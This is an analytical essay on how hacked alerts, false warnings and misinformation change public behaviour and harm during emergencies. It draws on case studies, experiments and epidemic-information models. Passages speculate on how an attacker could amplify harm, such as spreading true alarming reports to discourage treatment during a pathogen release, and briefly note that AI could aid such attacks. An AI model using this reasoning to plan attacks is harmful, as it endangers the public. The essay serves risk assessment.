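Checking whether an alert is real protects people from a false one but delays their response to a real attack. State officials had told residents to expect 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and the missile's arrival. Anyone who waited for the agency's tweet would have used up nearly all of that time.

Some of the distress lasted. Jones and Silver (2020) tracked how often thousands of Twitter users in Hawaii used anxious words. Users who had shown little anxiety before the alert stayed above their earlier level for days afterwards, while the most anxious users ended up below theirs. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because users picked out as the calmest in one period will tend to look less calm in the next, even if nothing has happened.

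One man had a heart attack soon after the alert and survived. He and his partner sued the state. The heart attack may be reaction harm, but people also have heart attacks when there is no alert, so one case isn't enough to establish the cause.

### Busy lines and silent sirens

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, somebody set off all 156 outdoor tornado sirens in Dallas, Texas. They sounded repeatedly until engineers shut the system down about an hour and a half later. The city received about 4,400 emergency calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., roughly twice what it usually gets in a whole night. More than 800 came within 15 minutes, and some callers waited six minutes for an answer, when the target was ten seconds. The city later encrypted the signals that control the sirens.

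A crowded emergency line is harder to manage than a crowded hospital. A nurse at the hospital door can see who is struggling to breathe, but a call-taker can't tell a cardiac arrest from a question about sirens before answering, so the delay affects everyone in the queue equally.

Attackers can also flood an emergency line without frightening anybody, much as hackers jammed the power companies' support lines during Ukraine's 2015 outage. In October 2016, people on Twitter shared a link that made some iPhones repeatedly call 911, the US emergency number. Police in Surprise, Arizona, received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes, and call centres in other states had similar trouble. Police arrested an 18-year-old, who said it was a prank gone wrong. Apple later changed its software so that users must confirm a call before their phone dials from a link. There were no confirmed deaths.

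Unanswered emergency calls can be fatal, though the best evidence comes from accidents rather than attacks. In September 2025, a faulty network upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and authorities linked at least two deaths to the failure. In Dallas, a month before the sirens went off, a six-month-old baby died after his babysitter waited on hold with 911, though nobody showed that a faster answer would have saved him.

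Missing alerts draw less attention than fake ones. In November 2025, criminals attacked CodeRED, a commercial service that many American towns and counties used to send emergency messages to residents. The company permanently shut down the old platform and moved customers to a new one using a backup from that March, so people who had signed up since then had to register again. Some places used social media and sent officers door to door instead. Luckily, no major disaster is known to have struck an affected town before it had a replacement, so the outage seems to have done little harm. The danger was greater in Sumy, a frequently shelled Ukrainian city, where the December 2023 attack on the mobile operator Kyivstar disabled the warning system for a time, according to the Greek site Euro2day.

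The Lahaina fire in Hawaii in August 2023 killed about 100 people, and officials never sounded the sirens. The head of the county's emergency agency said he feared that residents would mistake them for a tsunami warning and run inland, towards the flames. Nobody knows how many people the sirens would have saved, but the possible loss of life from not sounding them is far greater than the harm any false alert has caused in these cases.

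Officials who shut down a hijacked warning system risk leaving people without warning of a real emergency. In March 2019, someone set off the sirens in DeSoto and Lancaster, two towns near Dallas, in the middle of the night. The towns took the sirens offline when severe storms were forecast for the next day.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

The strongest evidence that false alarms add to later casualties comes from American tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio, the share of recent tornado warnings in the area that were not followed by a tornado. They controlled for each tornado's strength, the time of day and the kind of place it hit. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated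 with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

The effect is large, and deaths are a better measure than survey answers about what people would do. But false alarms were not randomly assigned. Where tornadoes are hard to forecast, residents may also have trouble seeing them coming, and statistical controls may not fully account for this.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action. Respondents had little idea what the ratio was, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter. Dow and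 Cutter (1998) found that an unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha did little to stop South Carolina residents from leaving for Hurricane Fran two months later. The survey by Lim and her colleagues makes it harder to explain how the effect reported by Simmons and Sutter would work, but it doesn't refute their finding, because people could learn to ignore a siren without being able to say how often it is wrong.

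It is also unclear how much of this applies to a hacked alert. A false-alarm ratio builds up over years, so one fake hardly changes it in Kyiv, where residents have lived through many genuine alerts. But in Hawaii, the only missile alert people had ever received was false. A hack also gives people reason to question who is sending the next message, but not to think the forecasters were wrong.

Some people stopped using the apps. Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia and Ukraine emergency apps hacked with fake nuclear alerts* relays a CNN report of a Russian who deleted the ministry's app because it was so vulnerable. In Ukraine, rumours spread that the hackers had stolen users' locations and infected their phones. The developers denied this and called it a manipulation meant to make people delete Air Alert, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on the "Air Raid Alert" App*. They offered no evidence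 of who was responsible for the rumours. Some users evidently did delete the app, since the press office explained how to reinstall it. If 1% of the 6 million active users had deleted it, 60,000 people would have stopped receiving warnings they still trusted. The developers could check how many users reinstalled the app, and how quickly.

### Why a trusted channel needs no persuasive skill

An outsider faking a warning has to imitate the authority that issues it. In November 2024, a message in the name of Ukrainian military intelligence warned of a huge air attack and spread through apps and social media. The agency called it a Russian fake and pointed to its grammatical mistakes, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster Evrokom. A language model could have corrected those mistakes, and more people might then have believed the message.

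An attacker who controls the real warning channel has much less need for good writing. The Dallas sirens carried no words, and the false radiation warning in Kyiv was two short, flat sentences, as a genuine one might be. The intruders were less convincing when they wrote their own material, because it included "Hi!" and obscenities, which no government would use to announce a nuclear strike. Better Russian or Ukrainian would have removed one clue, but people in Kyiv could still have checked Telegram and found that nobody else was reporting a missile. AI persuasion would probably add little here. AI help with breaking into the system could matter far more, but that is a hacking capability, which a test of a model's persuasiveness would not detect.

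## Does false information cause people to act differently in an emergency?

A false missile alert clearly caused people in Hawaii to hide in their bathrooms in January 2018, because they had no other reason to hide. Most cases are harder to judge. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine after reading that it is dangerous might have refused it anyway, and may have seen the story only because they follow people who distrust vaccines.

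People who see a false post about a hurricane can be much more likely to stay at home than people who don't, even if the post changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 residents have already decided to stay, and the other 800 leave. Half of those staying see a post saying that the forecasters are exaggerating, but only a tenth of those leaving do. Of the 180 people who saw the post, 100 (56%) stay, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 who didn't see it.

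Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. Forati and Ghose found that US counties where people shared more false stories about COVID-19 on Twitter struggled most to bring in restrictions. But *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) points out that those counties may have had more residents who thought the virus was harmless, and who would both share the stories and resist the rules.

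### Experiments with false stories

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who sees a false story. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this kind, run in September 2020 with 8,001 people in Britain and the United States. Some saw five social media posts containing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and the others saw accurate posts. Compared with the accurate posts, the false ones reduced the share of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 points in the United States.

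De Saint Laurent and her colleagues make two good objections to the trial. No vaccine was available yet, so the decision was hypothetical. The trial's researchers also asked participants after every post whether it had made them less inclined to get vaccinated, which could itself have suggested the answer. Heidi Larson, one of those researchers, acknowledged that the trial couldn't reproduce a real social media platform, according to Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*.

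Single false stories seem to have less effect. *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* (Greene and Murphy, 2021) tested invented stories about COVID-19 on 3,746 people. One story said that people with ties to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook data, had developed Ireland's forthcoming contact-tracing app. Its readers were 5% less willing to download the app. A story about hidden side effects of a vaccine did not significantly change people's intention to get vaccinated.

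Some participants falsely remembered hearing the invented app story before. They were 7% less likely to want the app than people who had read the story but didn't claim to have heard it before, according to The Conversation. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so people who already distrusted the app may have found the story more familiar.

De Saint Laurent and her colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first, in June 2021, they showed three headlines to each of 1,269 unvaccinated people. One group's headlines included an invented story in favor of COVID-19 vaccines, another's included an invented story against them, and a third group saw no invented story. The invented stories had no detectable effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated. In the third experiment, seeing a false anti-vaccine headline repeatedly made people rate it as more accurate, but their intentions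 hardly changed. Evidence that people believe a claim is therefore not enough to show that they will act on it.

These results conflict with Loomba's less than they seem. The first Dublin experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. A fall of six percentage points in an answer that about half of people give is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The Dublin team could easily have missed an effect as large as Loomba's, and they also showed people one false headline, while Loomba's team showed five.

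The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. That seems right to me for brief exposure to strangers' claims. But almost all of the experiments behind this conclusion measured what people said they would do. *Debriefing works* describes an exception, a set of laboratory studies in which psychologists tried to convince participants, falsely, that a particular food had once made them sick. Many believed it and were then unwilling to eat the food when the researchers offered it. However, refusing a snack has almost no consequences, so this is weak evidence about who would refuse an antidote.

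### How many people see the story

A persuasive falsehood does little harm if few people see it, so Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) considered both persuasiveness and reach. They tested how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links shared on Facebook from January to March 2021. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, gives the main figures.

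Seeing a false claim lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users, or one view for every 27 people, so the average effect across all users was about 0.05 points. Unflagged links that made vaccines sound harmful lowered intentions by an average of 2.28 points across all users, about 46 times as much. Many of these links came from mainstream newspapers. More than 50 million people saw one Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

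The 46-fold difference depends on adding up the effects of all these views. If the tenth alarming article changes a reader's mind less than the first did, the true figure for the unflagged links is below 2.28. The data also leave out videos, photographs and text that users posted directly. Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, which partly explains their small audience, but fact-checkers would have flagged very little in the first hours after an attack.

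I still find the main result convincing because the difference in views is so large. It also suggests that an attacker may not need to lie. An attacker who wants people to refuse an antibiotic could circulate a true report of one patient's terrible reaction to it. Newspapers might repeat the report, and fact-checkers could not call it false.

### When the source is trusted

The experiments mostly used anonymous posts and unfamiliar headlines. People may respond much more strongly to someone they listen to every day. In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) studied two hosts on the American channel Fox News who disagreed about COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Tucker Carlson warned from late January 2020 that the virus was a serious threat. Sean Hannity largely ignored it in February, then played it down until mid-March. Their programmes ran one after the other and had been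 similar before this disagreement, so comparing their audiences is fairer than comparing Fox viewers with everyone else.

In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or older, Hannity's viewers reported taking precautions, such as washing their hands more or avoiding large events, four or five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's viewers three or four days earlier. But people who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity, and respondents were recalling dates from weeks before.

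Bursztyn and his colleagues therefore looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with the virus. In some places, more people have the television on when Hannity airs, whatever channel they watch. If Fox News is also popular there, more of them will watch him. The researchers controlled for each of these factors separately and used only their combination to predict how much more people watched Hannity than Carlson. Counties where this combination raised Hannity's relative audience by one standard deviation had 26% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April.

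The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A simpler comparison that didn't use viewing habits this way gave only 4% more deaths by 28 March. Bursztyn and his colleagues suggest that errors in the viewing data and a stronger effect in older counties could explain the gap, but a sixfold difference is large enough to leave doubt. Many counties also had few or no deaths by then, which makes percentages unstable, although the researchers report that their estimates do not depend on the counties with no deaths. Differences in staying at home, measured from phone data, peaked at only 0.8 percentage points, so most of the effect would have to come from precautions that nobody measured directly.

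The timing is better evidence. The programmes differed most in mid-February, their viewers' precautions differed most about two weeks later, and differences in cases and then deaths followed. If Hannity's viewers had always been more vulnerable, there would be no obvious reason for that sequence.

As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, the radio host Rush Limbaugh and other conservative commentators suggested that the warnings were exaggerated. *Political storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to estimate that 34% of likely Trump voters in Florida evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap remained among people who lived within 150 metres of each other, and it had not existed in earlier hurricanes.

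This study measured what people did in a real emergency, so it is more relevant to an attack than any of the survey experiments. But the researchers inferred people's politics from how their neighbourhoods had voted, and they could not tell who had heard Limbaugh. Other things had also changed since the previous year's hurricane, including the president. And leaving can be more dangerous than the storm, as with Hurricane Rita, so some people who ignored the Irma warnings may have been safer at home.

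There is also a little randomised evidence about trusted voices. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment with 316 people, in which researchers showed some participants Donald Trump's tweets against vaccines and others his tweets about golf. The vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines. The sample was small and not representative, and the experiment again measured an attitude, not behaviour, but the researchers did control who saw which tweets.

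A foreign operator can't easily gain the trust that Limbaugh or Trump had with their audiences, but can give a trusted person a claim to repeat. That may matter more than writing a better false story.

### The Southport stabbings

The 2024 riots in Britain are the closest recent example of an attack followed by a false story and then public violence. On 29 July, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana killed three girls aged six, seven and nine at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He seriously wounded eight other children and two adults, according to Hyphen's *Police chief* (2025). Riots followed in Southport and then in other towns and cities, with attacks on mosques and on hotels that housed asylum seekers.

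The Lead's *Southport riots, two-tier policing claims rejected and an information vacuum* reports that shortly before 5 p.m. on the day of the stabbings, somebody falsely claimed on X that the attacker was an asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati who had arrived by boat in 2023. The name was invented. Users reposted the claim several thousand times, and a website called Channel3Now repeated it about an hour later. The next day, when the disorder began, police said the claim was false, but the law prevented them from naming the suspect, who was under 18.

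A parliamentary inquiry by the Home Affairs Committee concluded that official silence had left room for false claims. According to The Independent, the committee found that millions of people had seen the post with the false name. Prosecutors had advised the police not to reveal the suspect's religion. The committee called this advice "regrettable" and "inconsistent", as quoted by Osman in *CPS silence fuelled false claims Southport killer was Muslim, rules parliamentary committee*.

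Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, said that "dangerous fictions" about the killer had helped to spark the unrest, according to PoliticsHome. His claim is plausible for the first night, when a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport although the killer was not a Muslim. But a judge allowed the press to name the killer, Rudakubana, on 1 August, and some of the worst violence came the following weekend. Those rioters had missed the correction, disbelieved it, or would have been angry without the false name.

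The riots clearly had other causes too. The police inspectorate cites deprivation, migration policy and falling trust in the police, among others, in HMICFRS's *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*. England's children's commissioner interviewed 14 children charged over the riots and found that most had joined in out of curiosity, excitement or hostility to the police. The sample is small, and children facing charges have reason to play down racism, but their accounts suggest that not every rioter had been fooled by the false story. Police tactics probably also affected the scale of the violence, since several forces were unprepared for it, according to the BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*.

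Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held a separate inquiry into the role of social media. *An Urgent Call for Action* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes misinformation as "inflaming tensions and fuelling violence". Neither parliamentary inquiry could say how many fewer people would have rioted without the invented name. There is no good evidence that a hostile state invented the name, so the case may not involve an information operation. Nobody died in the riots, so the amplification factor for deaths is 1, but many people were injured and the riots caused great fear among Muslims and asylum seekers.

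Elsewhere, researchers have found better causal evidence that messages can lead to violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, mainly in places where more people used the platform. The link largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages, which is hard to explain if the posts only reflected existing anger. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott studied a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsis in Rwanda in 1994, comparing villages that could receive it with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. If that is right, the broadcasts did terrible harm, but most of the violence would have happened without them.

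### Are the harms overstated?

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Budak and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, argue that public debate overstates it, because most people see little false or inflammatory content and exposure is concentrated in a small group who often seek it out. Watts, who worked on the Facebook study, also co-wrote this paper. Ecker and colleagues reply in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that a small average effect can hide serious effects, because some people are much more susceptible than others and exposure builds up over time.

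Budak and her colleagues are right that large view counts are poor evidence of harm, and an experiment in Brazil supports them. Before the 2022 presidential election, Ventura and colleagues paid some WhatsApp users to stop downloading photos and videos automatically. These users encountered fewer false rumours, but their beliefs became no more accurate. But an election campaign gives people many other sources of information, and a few weeks with less misinformation may not undo years of it.

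For violence, however, the average effect is nearly useless as a measure of risk. If five million people see a story with an invented name and 500 of them join a riot because of it, the story has changed the behaviour of 0.01% of its audience. An experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly fail to detect that effect, yet 500 people are enough to attack a mosque. So the finding that false stories barely change the average person's intentions doesn't rule out that they can start a riot.

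When a false story leads people to refuse medical treatment, the harm depends on who believes it. Suppose an attacker exposes 500 people to a pathogen in a city of a million, and a false story persuades 1% of the city to refuse the antidote. If those 10,000 people are spread evenly across the city, only five of them need the antidote. If the story circulates mainly in the neighbourhood where the release happened, it could persuade 100 of the 500 while persuading far fewer people overall. Concentrated exposure to false information would therefore make this attack deadlier, although Budak and her colleagues offer it as a reason for less concern.

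### Evidence from an actual attack

Nobody has randomly assigned people to see a false message during an attack, and no ethics board would allow it. Applying the existing evidence to an attack therefore requires adjustments, some of which would raise the estimated effect while others would lower it.

Bursztyn and his colleagues suggest that viewers may have been easier to persuade early in the pandemic because they knew so little about the virus. Most people know even less about the treatment for a nerve agent, so false claims about it may also persuade them easily. But seeing neighbours fall ill could make them more willing to accept treatment.

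The gap between intention and behaviour also depends on how difficult the action is. Somebody who decides to flee a city needs a car, fuel and somewhere to go, and may give up before leaving, while somebody who decides not to collect a course of antibiotics only has to stay at home. A message that discourages action may therefore affect behaviour more often than one that encourages it, even if both persuade the same number of people.

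Researchers could learn more from false messages that reach some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The hack of Ukraine's Air Alert app may be such a case, because Kyiv's own alert app kept working normally. Researchers could use anonymous location data, like that used for Hurricane Irma, to compare how many users of each app left home or went to a shelter in the 15 minutes before the air force denied the warnings. The two groups of users may differ, but comparing their movements on earlier nights would show by how much.

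## What do models of disease and information spreading together show?

Researchers can use a mathematical model to simulate the same outbreak with and without a false story. These models suggest that false information adds the most infections when a disease can only just keep spreading. Their estimates of the size of the effect are much less reliable, because modellers have mostly had to guess how people would respond to the story.

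### The simplest epidemic model

Most of this work builds on a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are immune. If s, i and r are the shares of the population in each group, they change over time like this:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

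Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. The reproduction number, R = β/γ, is the total number of people one infected person would infect. For example, somebody who infects 0.3 people a day and stays infectious for five days (γ = 0.2) infects 1.5 people. Epidemiologists write R0 for the value of R at the start, before anyone is immune or has changed their behaviour. An outbreak dies out if R is below 1, but if R is above 1 it grows until there are too few susceptible people left to sustain it.

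The model also gives the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dr = −Rs, so s = exp(−Rr) if almost everybody was susceptible at the start. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected, the recovered share is z and the susceptible share is 1 − z. That gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Since z appears on both sides, we have to find it by trial. For R = 1.2, putting 0.31 into the right-hand side gives 0.311, so about 31% of people catch the disease.

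### Why the threshold matters

Suppose that everybody wears a mask, which halves an infected person's chance of passing on the disease, and that a false story persuades one person in eight to stop. Those people become twice as infectious, so R rises by 12.5%. The effect depends heavily on where R started:

| R without the story | R with it | Infected without it | Infected with it | Added infections per million people | Added people ill at the peak, per million |
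| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | almost nobody | 13% | 126,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.35 | 31% | 47% | 156,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 80% | 85% | 57,000 | 42,000 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 94% | 96% | 20,000 | 43,000 |

If a hostile operation had spread the story, the operation would have added 156,000 infections per million people at R = 1.2, 50% more than without it. At R = 3 it would have added only 20,000, because nearly everybody catches the disease anyway. The story can do the most damage relative to the original outbreak when R starts just below 1, since it can turn a few short chains of infection into an epidemic.

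Total infections can understate the harm from a very contagious disease, though. The last column uses the same model's formula for the share of people ill at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. At R = 3, the story adds about twice as many people to the peak as at R = 1.2. If hospitals are already full, some patients who would have caught the disease anyway may die because they fell ill at the same time as so many others.

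One person in eight is a lot to persuade. A story that persuaded only 1.5% of people to take off their masks would still add more than 20,000 infections per million people at R = 1.2, but only about 3,000 at R = 3. That 1.5% is about the size of the effect on vaccination intentions in the Facebook study by Allen, Watts and Rand.

These figures assume that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, nobody is immune at the start, recovery gives lasting immunity and no vaccine arrives. They also assume a population large enough for chance not to matter, although a real outbreak with R just above 1 often dies out by chance. The most doubtful assumption is that R stays the same throughout, which means people keep meeting each other as usual even as their neighbours die.

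Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, tested this last assumption on COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. They compared a model with constant transmission with three in which transmission falls as deaths rise. In one of these,

β(t) = β0 exp(−ζδI)

where δI is the number of deaths per day and ζ measures how strongly people react to them. Each of the three fitted the data better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model gave a lower R0 but more infections in total. It had to explain the early slowdown in deaths by making the virus less contagious, and then, with nobody becoming more careful, the simulated epidemic kept going until it ran short of susceptible people.

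The table above probably overstates the added infections, because people would become more careful as deaths rose. But false information could also weaken that reaction. With ζ = 0.05, ten deaths a day cut transmission to 61% of its normal level. If a false claim that the deaths were invented halved ζ, the same ten deaths would cut it only to 78%.

### Fear as a second contagion

*Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (Epstein, Parker and colleagues, 2008) models fear as something people catch from each other. People catch the disease only from somebody who is infected, but they catch fear from anybody who is infected, frightened or both. Fear therefore tends to spread faster than the disease if the two are equally contagious. Frightened people may hide, which slows the disease. As their fear fades, they come out again, and if some people are still infectious, a second wave begins.

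*Triple contagion*, which builds on this model, says this happened in the 1918 influenza pandemic and with COVID-19. That may be partly right, but new variants and changes in official restrictions also affected the COVID-19 waves, so the waves alone can't confirm the model.

Epstein and his colleagues also simulated what happens when frightened people flee. Their model had 1,800 people moving around a grid, and they averaged 30 runs. When everybody ignored their fear, 99.9% caught the disease. That fell to 27.8% when everybody hid, but it was 64% when 90% hid and 10% fled.

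Some of that increase could have come from fewer people hiding. When the 10% who fled were replaced with 10% who carried on as normal, 32% caught the disease according to the paper's text, or 35% according to its table. So flight accounts for about 30 of the 36 added percentage points. People who hide form a barrier around the outbreak, and a few infected people who flee can carry the disease across it. The disease reached the far corner of the grid in 92% of runs with flight, compared with 17% when everybody hid.

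This suggests that a frightening message could either reduce or increase the harm from an attack with a contagious disease. A message that keeps people at home may save lives, whatever the sender intended, but one that leads a tenth of them to leave for another city could do great harm. The exact percentages mean little because Epstein and colleagues did not fit the model to any real outbreak. In the model, frightened people also hide for eight times as long as the illness lasts, which few households could manage.

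Fear can also spread in these models without any disease. In one model from *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models*, a single frightened person can start an outbreak of fear in a healthy population, much as a hoax might. Researchers still use this general approach. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (Kitson, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a whole country.

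### Warnings that spread from person to person

Other models describe how accurate warnings spread. *Effects of behavioral observability and social proof on the coupled epidemic-awareness dynamics* cites 2009 work by Funk and colleagues as an early example. *On the dynamical interplay between awareness and epidemic spreading in multiplex networks* (Granell, Gómez and Arenas, 2013) places the same people in two networks. They catch the disease through physical contacts in one and hear about it through the other, which includes online friends. People who know about the disease protect themselves, but they may later forget or stop caring.

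If 30% of people are aware of a disease and awareness halves their risk, the average risk falls by 15%, and in a well-mixed population the disease needs an R above about 1.18 to spread. But Granell and colleagues found that if a warning spreads below a critical rate, people forget it faster than they pass it on, so it does nothing to stop the disease from taking hold. Above that rate, the disease has to be more contagious to spread than it would without the warning.

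This research did not cover false information, but its result suggests that an attacker could do harm just by making people less willing to pass on a true warning. If the warning was barely spreading, a small drop in sharing could end it. However, the model covers diseases that people can catch repeatedly, and in its simulations awareness gives complete protection. The networks were also artificial, typically with 1,000 people.

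The source of people's awareness also matters. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks*, found that people can make an outbreak less likely by reacting to infections nearby, but not by reacting to the total number of cases. The total is close to zero when an outbreak begins, so people who rely on it have almost nothing to react to.

### Adding false advice

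In *Misinformation making a disease outbreak worse*, Brainard and Hunter (2020) simulated 1,600 people who pass on both diseases and health advice. Half of the advice entering the simulation is harmful, but people share it more readily than good advice, as researchers had observed on Twitter. Each piece of advice changes how often a person takes precautions.

Brainard and Hunter report that harmful advice raised R by 40%, but they chose this figure themselves. They adjusted the effect of each piece of advice until R had risen by that much, and they acknowledge picking the target "for convenience". What the simulation adds is an estimate of how many more people would then be infected, and the final-size equation gives almost the same answer:

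| | R | Infected in the simulation | Infected by the final-size equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza, no advice circulating | 1.46 | 59% | 56% |
| Influenza, with harmful advice | 2.08 | 83% | 82% |
| Norovirus, no advice circulating | 1.90 | 79% | 77% |
| Norovirus, with harmful advice | 2.66 | 92% | 91% |

The same 40% increase adds about 24 percentage points for influenza but only 13 for norovirus, which started further above the threshold. A simulation with daily movements and circles of friends agrees closely with a one-line equation. This is reassuring, but it also means that the extra detail adds little information about the size of the epidemic once someone has chosen R.

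In *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) used much more data. They collected nearly 26 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from more than 2 million American users in 2021, and identified accounts that had shared links to unreliable news sites. They then estimated how many people in each of 341 counties might be misinformed, and used records of mobile phone movements to build a network of about 20 million simulated people.

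In the model's worst case, people become misinformed as soon as one account they retweet is misinformed, while in its best case it takes 20 such accounts. The share of the population infected rises from about 44% in the best case to 58% in the worst, a relative increase of 32%. Infections also peak two weeks earlier, at six times the level. Across the whole United States, the additional 14% would be nearly 47 million people.

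That figure depends on the model's assumptions and does not estimate how many people misinformation actually infected. In the model, misinformed people are certain to catch the disease from an infected contact, while everyone else has a 1% chance. Each person has 25 contacts and stays infectious for five days. In a fully misinformed population, one person could infect all 25 contacts, which is more than the usual estimates for measles. If nobody were misinformed, R would be about 1.25 (25 × 0.01 × 5), close to the epidemic threshold of 1, where any increase in transmission has a large effect. Real behavior is less sharply divided, since people who distrust vaccines still take some precautions and people who trust them take some risks.

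DeVerna and colleagues say that their parameters are somewhat arbitrary and describe the result as a bound on the harm. It may not be a bound, because in their supplementary runs the gap between the two cases was widest with fewer than 25 contacts, so the same model can give more than 14%.

The researchers also tried a simpler model with less extreme numbers, in which half of the population is misinformed and three times as likely to catch the disease. A further 29% of people became infected than if everybody had the lower risk. This is still a large effect, but it requires half of the population to be misinformed. In some versions, misinformed people mix mainly with each other. When the disease is contagious enough, nearly all of them become infected, but their separation protects everybody else.

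### False messages about electricity and traffic

A false message could also overload a power grid or a road network by getting many people to do the same thing at once. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) simulates fake messages that lead London households to shift some of their electricity use to a time of high demand. If 30% of residents received the message and some forwarded it, 9.4% to 26.8% of the population would comply. On a heavily loaded grid, that would black out 5.6% to 100% of residents.

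As with epidemics, a small disturbance can do great damage to a system that is already near its limit, and spare capacity greatly reduces the harm. In a simulation where 17% of people complied, 35.4% of consumers lost power when the lines could carry 10% more than their usual peak. That share fell to 5.9% with 15% to spare and to 1.4% with 20%.

The compliance figures come from a survey of 5,124 people, who rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use. Raman and colleagues then had to guess how likely a person who gave each rating was to comply. By one of their conversions, a person who answers 5 has a 50% chance of complying, and by another the chance is 12.5%. Much of the uncertainty about the size of the blackout therefore comes from not knowing how often people do what they say they will.

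Several of the same researchers simulated false reports of blocked roads at ten places in Chicago (Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*). When 25% of drivers acted on the reports, about 1,100 of more than 5 million daily journeys took at least an hour longer. When 75% did, the number was about 29,300, roughly 27 times as many but still only about 0.6% of journeys. When half did, 9.3% of journeys took longer, while 7.3% became quicker because some roads had emptied.

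In Waniek and colleagues' survey, 89% of people rated their likelihood of following a traffic alert at 6 out of 10 or higher. But their simulation leaves false reports uncorrected for 24 hours, while real drivers would presumably notice within an hour or two that the road was open. It also sends drivers along the shortest route, when most people would choose the fastest.

### How good are the inputs?

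Many parts of these models rest on good measurements, but nobody has measured well how much a false message changes the precautions people take. Brainard and Hunter took the number of people someone meets in a day from British surveys and the length of each illness from medical studies, and DeVerna and colleagues could observe who retweeted whom. To reach their 40% target, Brainard and Hunter needed each piece of advice to change the time people spend taking precautions by about one percentage point for influenza and two for norovirus. They derived those figures from the target, not from observing people. DeVerna and colleagues chose extreme values, and in Pant's models ζ is whatever number best fits the deaths.

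*Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling* (2024) similarly argues that models of disease and behaviour often rest on ad hoc assumptions with little connection to data. Its own model uses surveys of how people around the world behaved during COVID-19. *Lattice Model for Influenza Spreading with Spontaneous Behavioral Changes* compared several ways awareness might spread with a survey of Italians' perceived risk during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Both are improvements, although the Italian survey measured awareness, not behaviour.

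A model that fits past data can still fail to predict what happens next. In *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025), researchers fitted a model that left out changes in behaviour to hospital admissions in New York City up to July 2020. It matched the first wave reasonably well but failed to predict the second. Pant and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models that included behaviour did better than models that left it out on data the modellers had not used for fitting.

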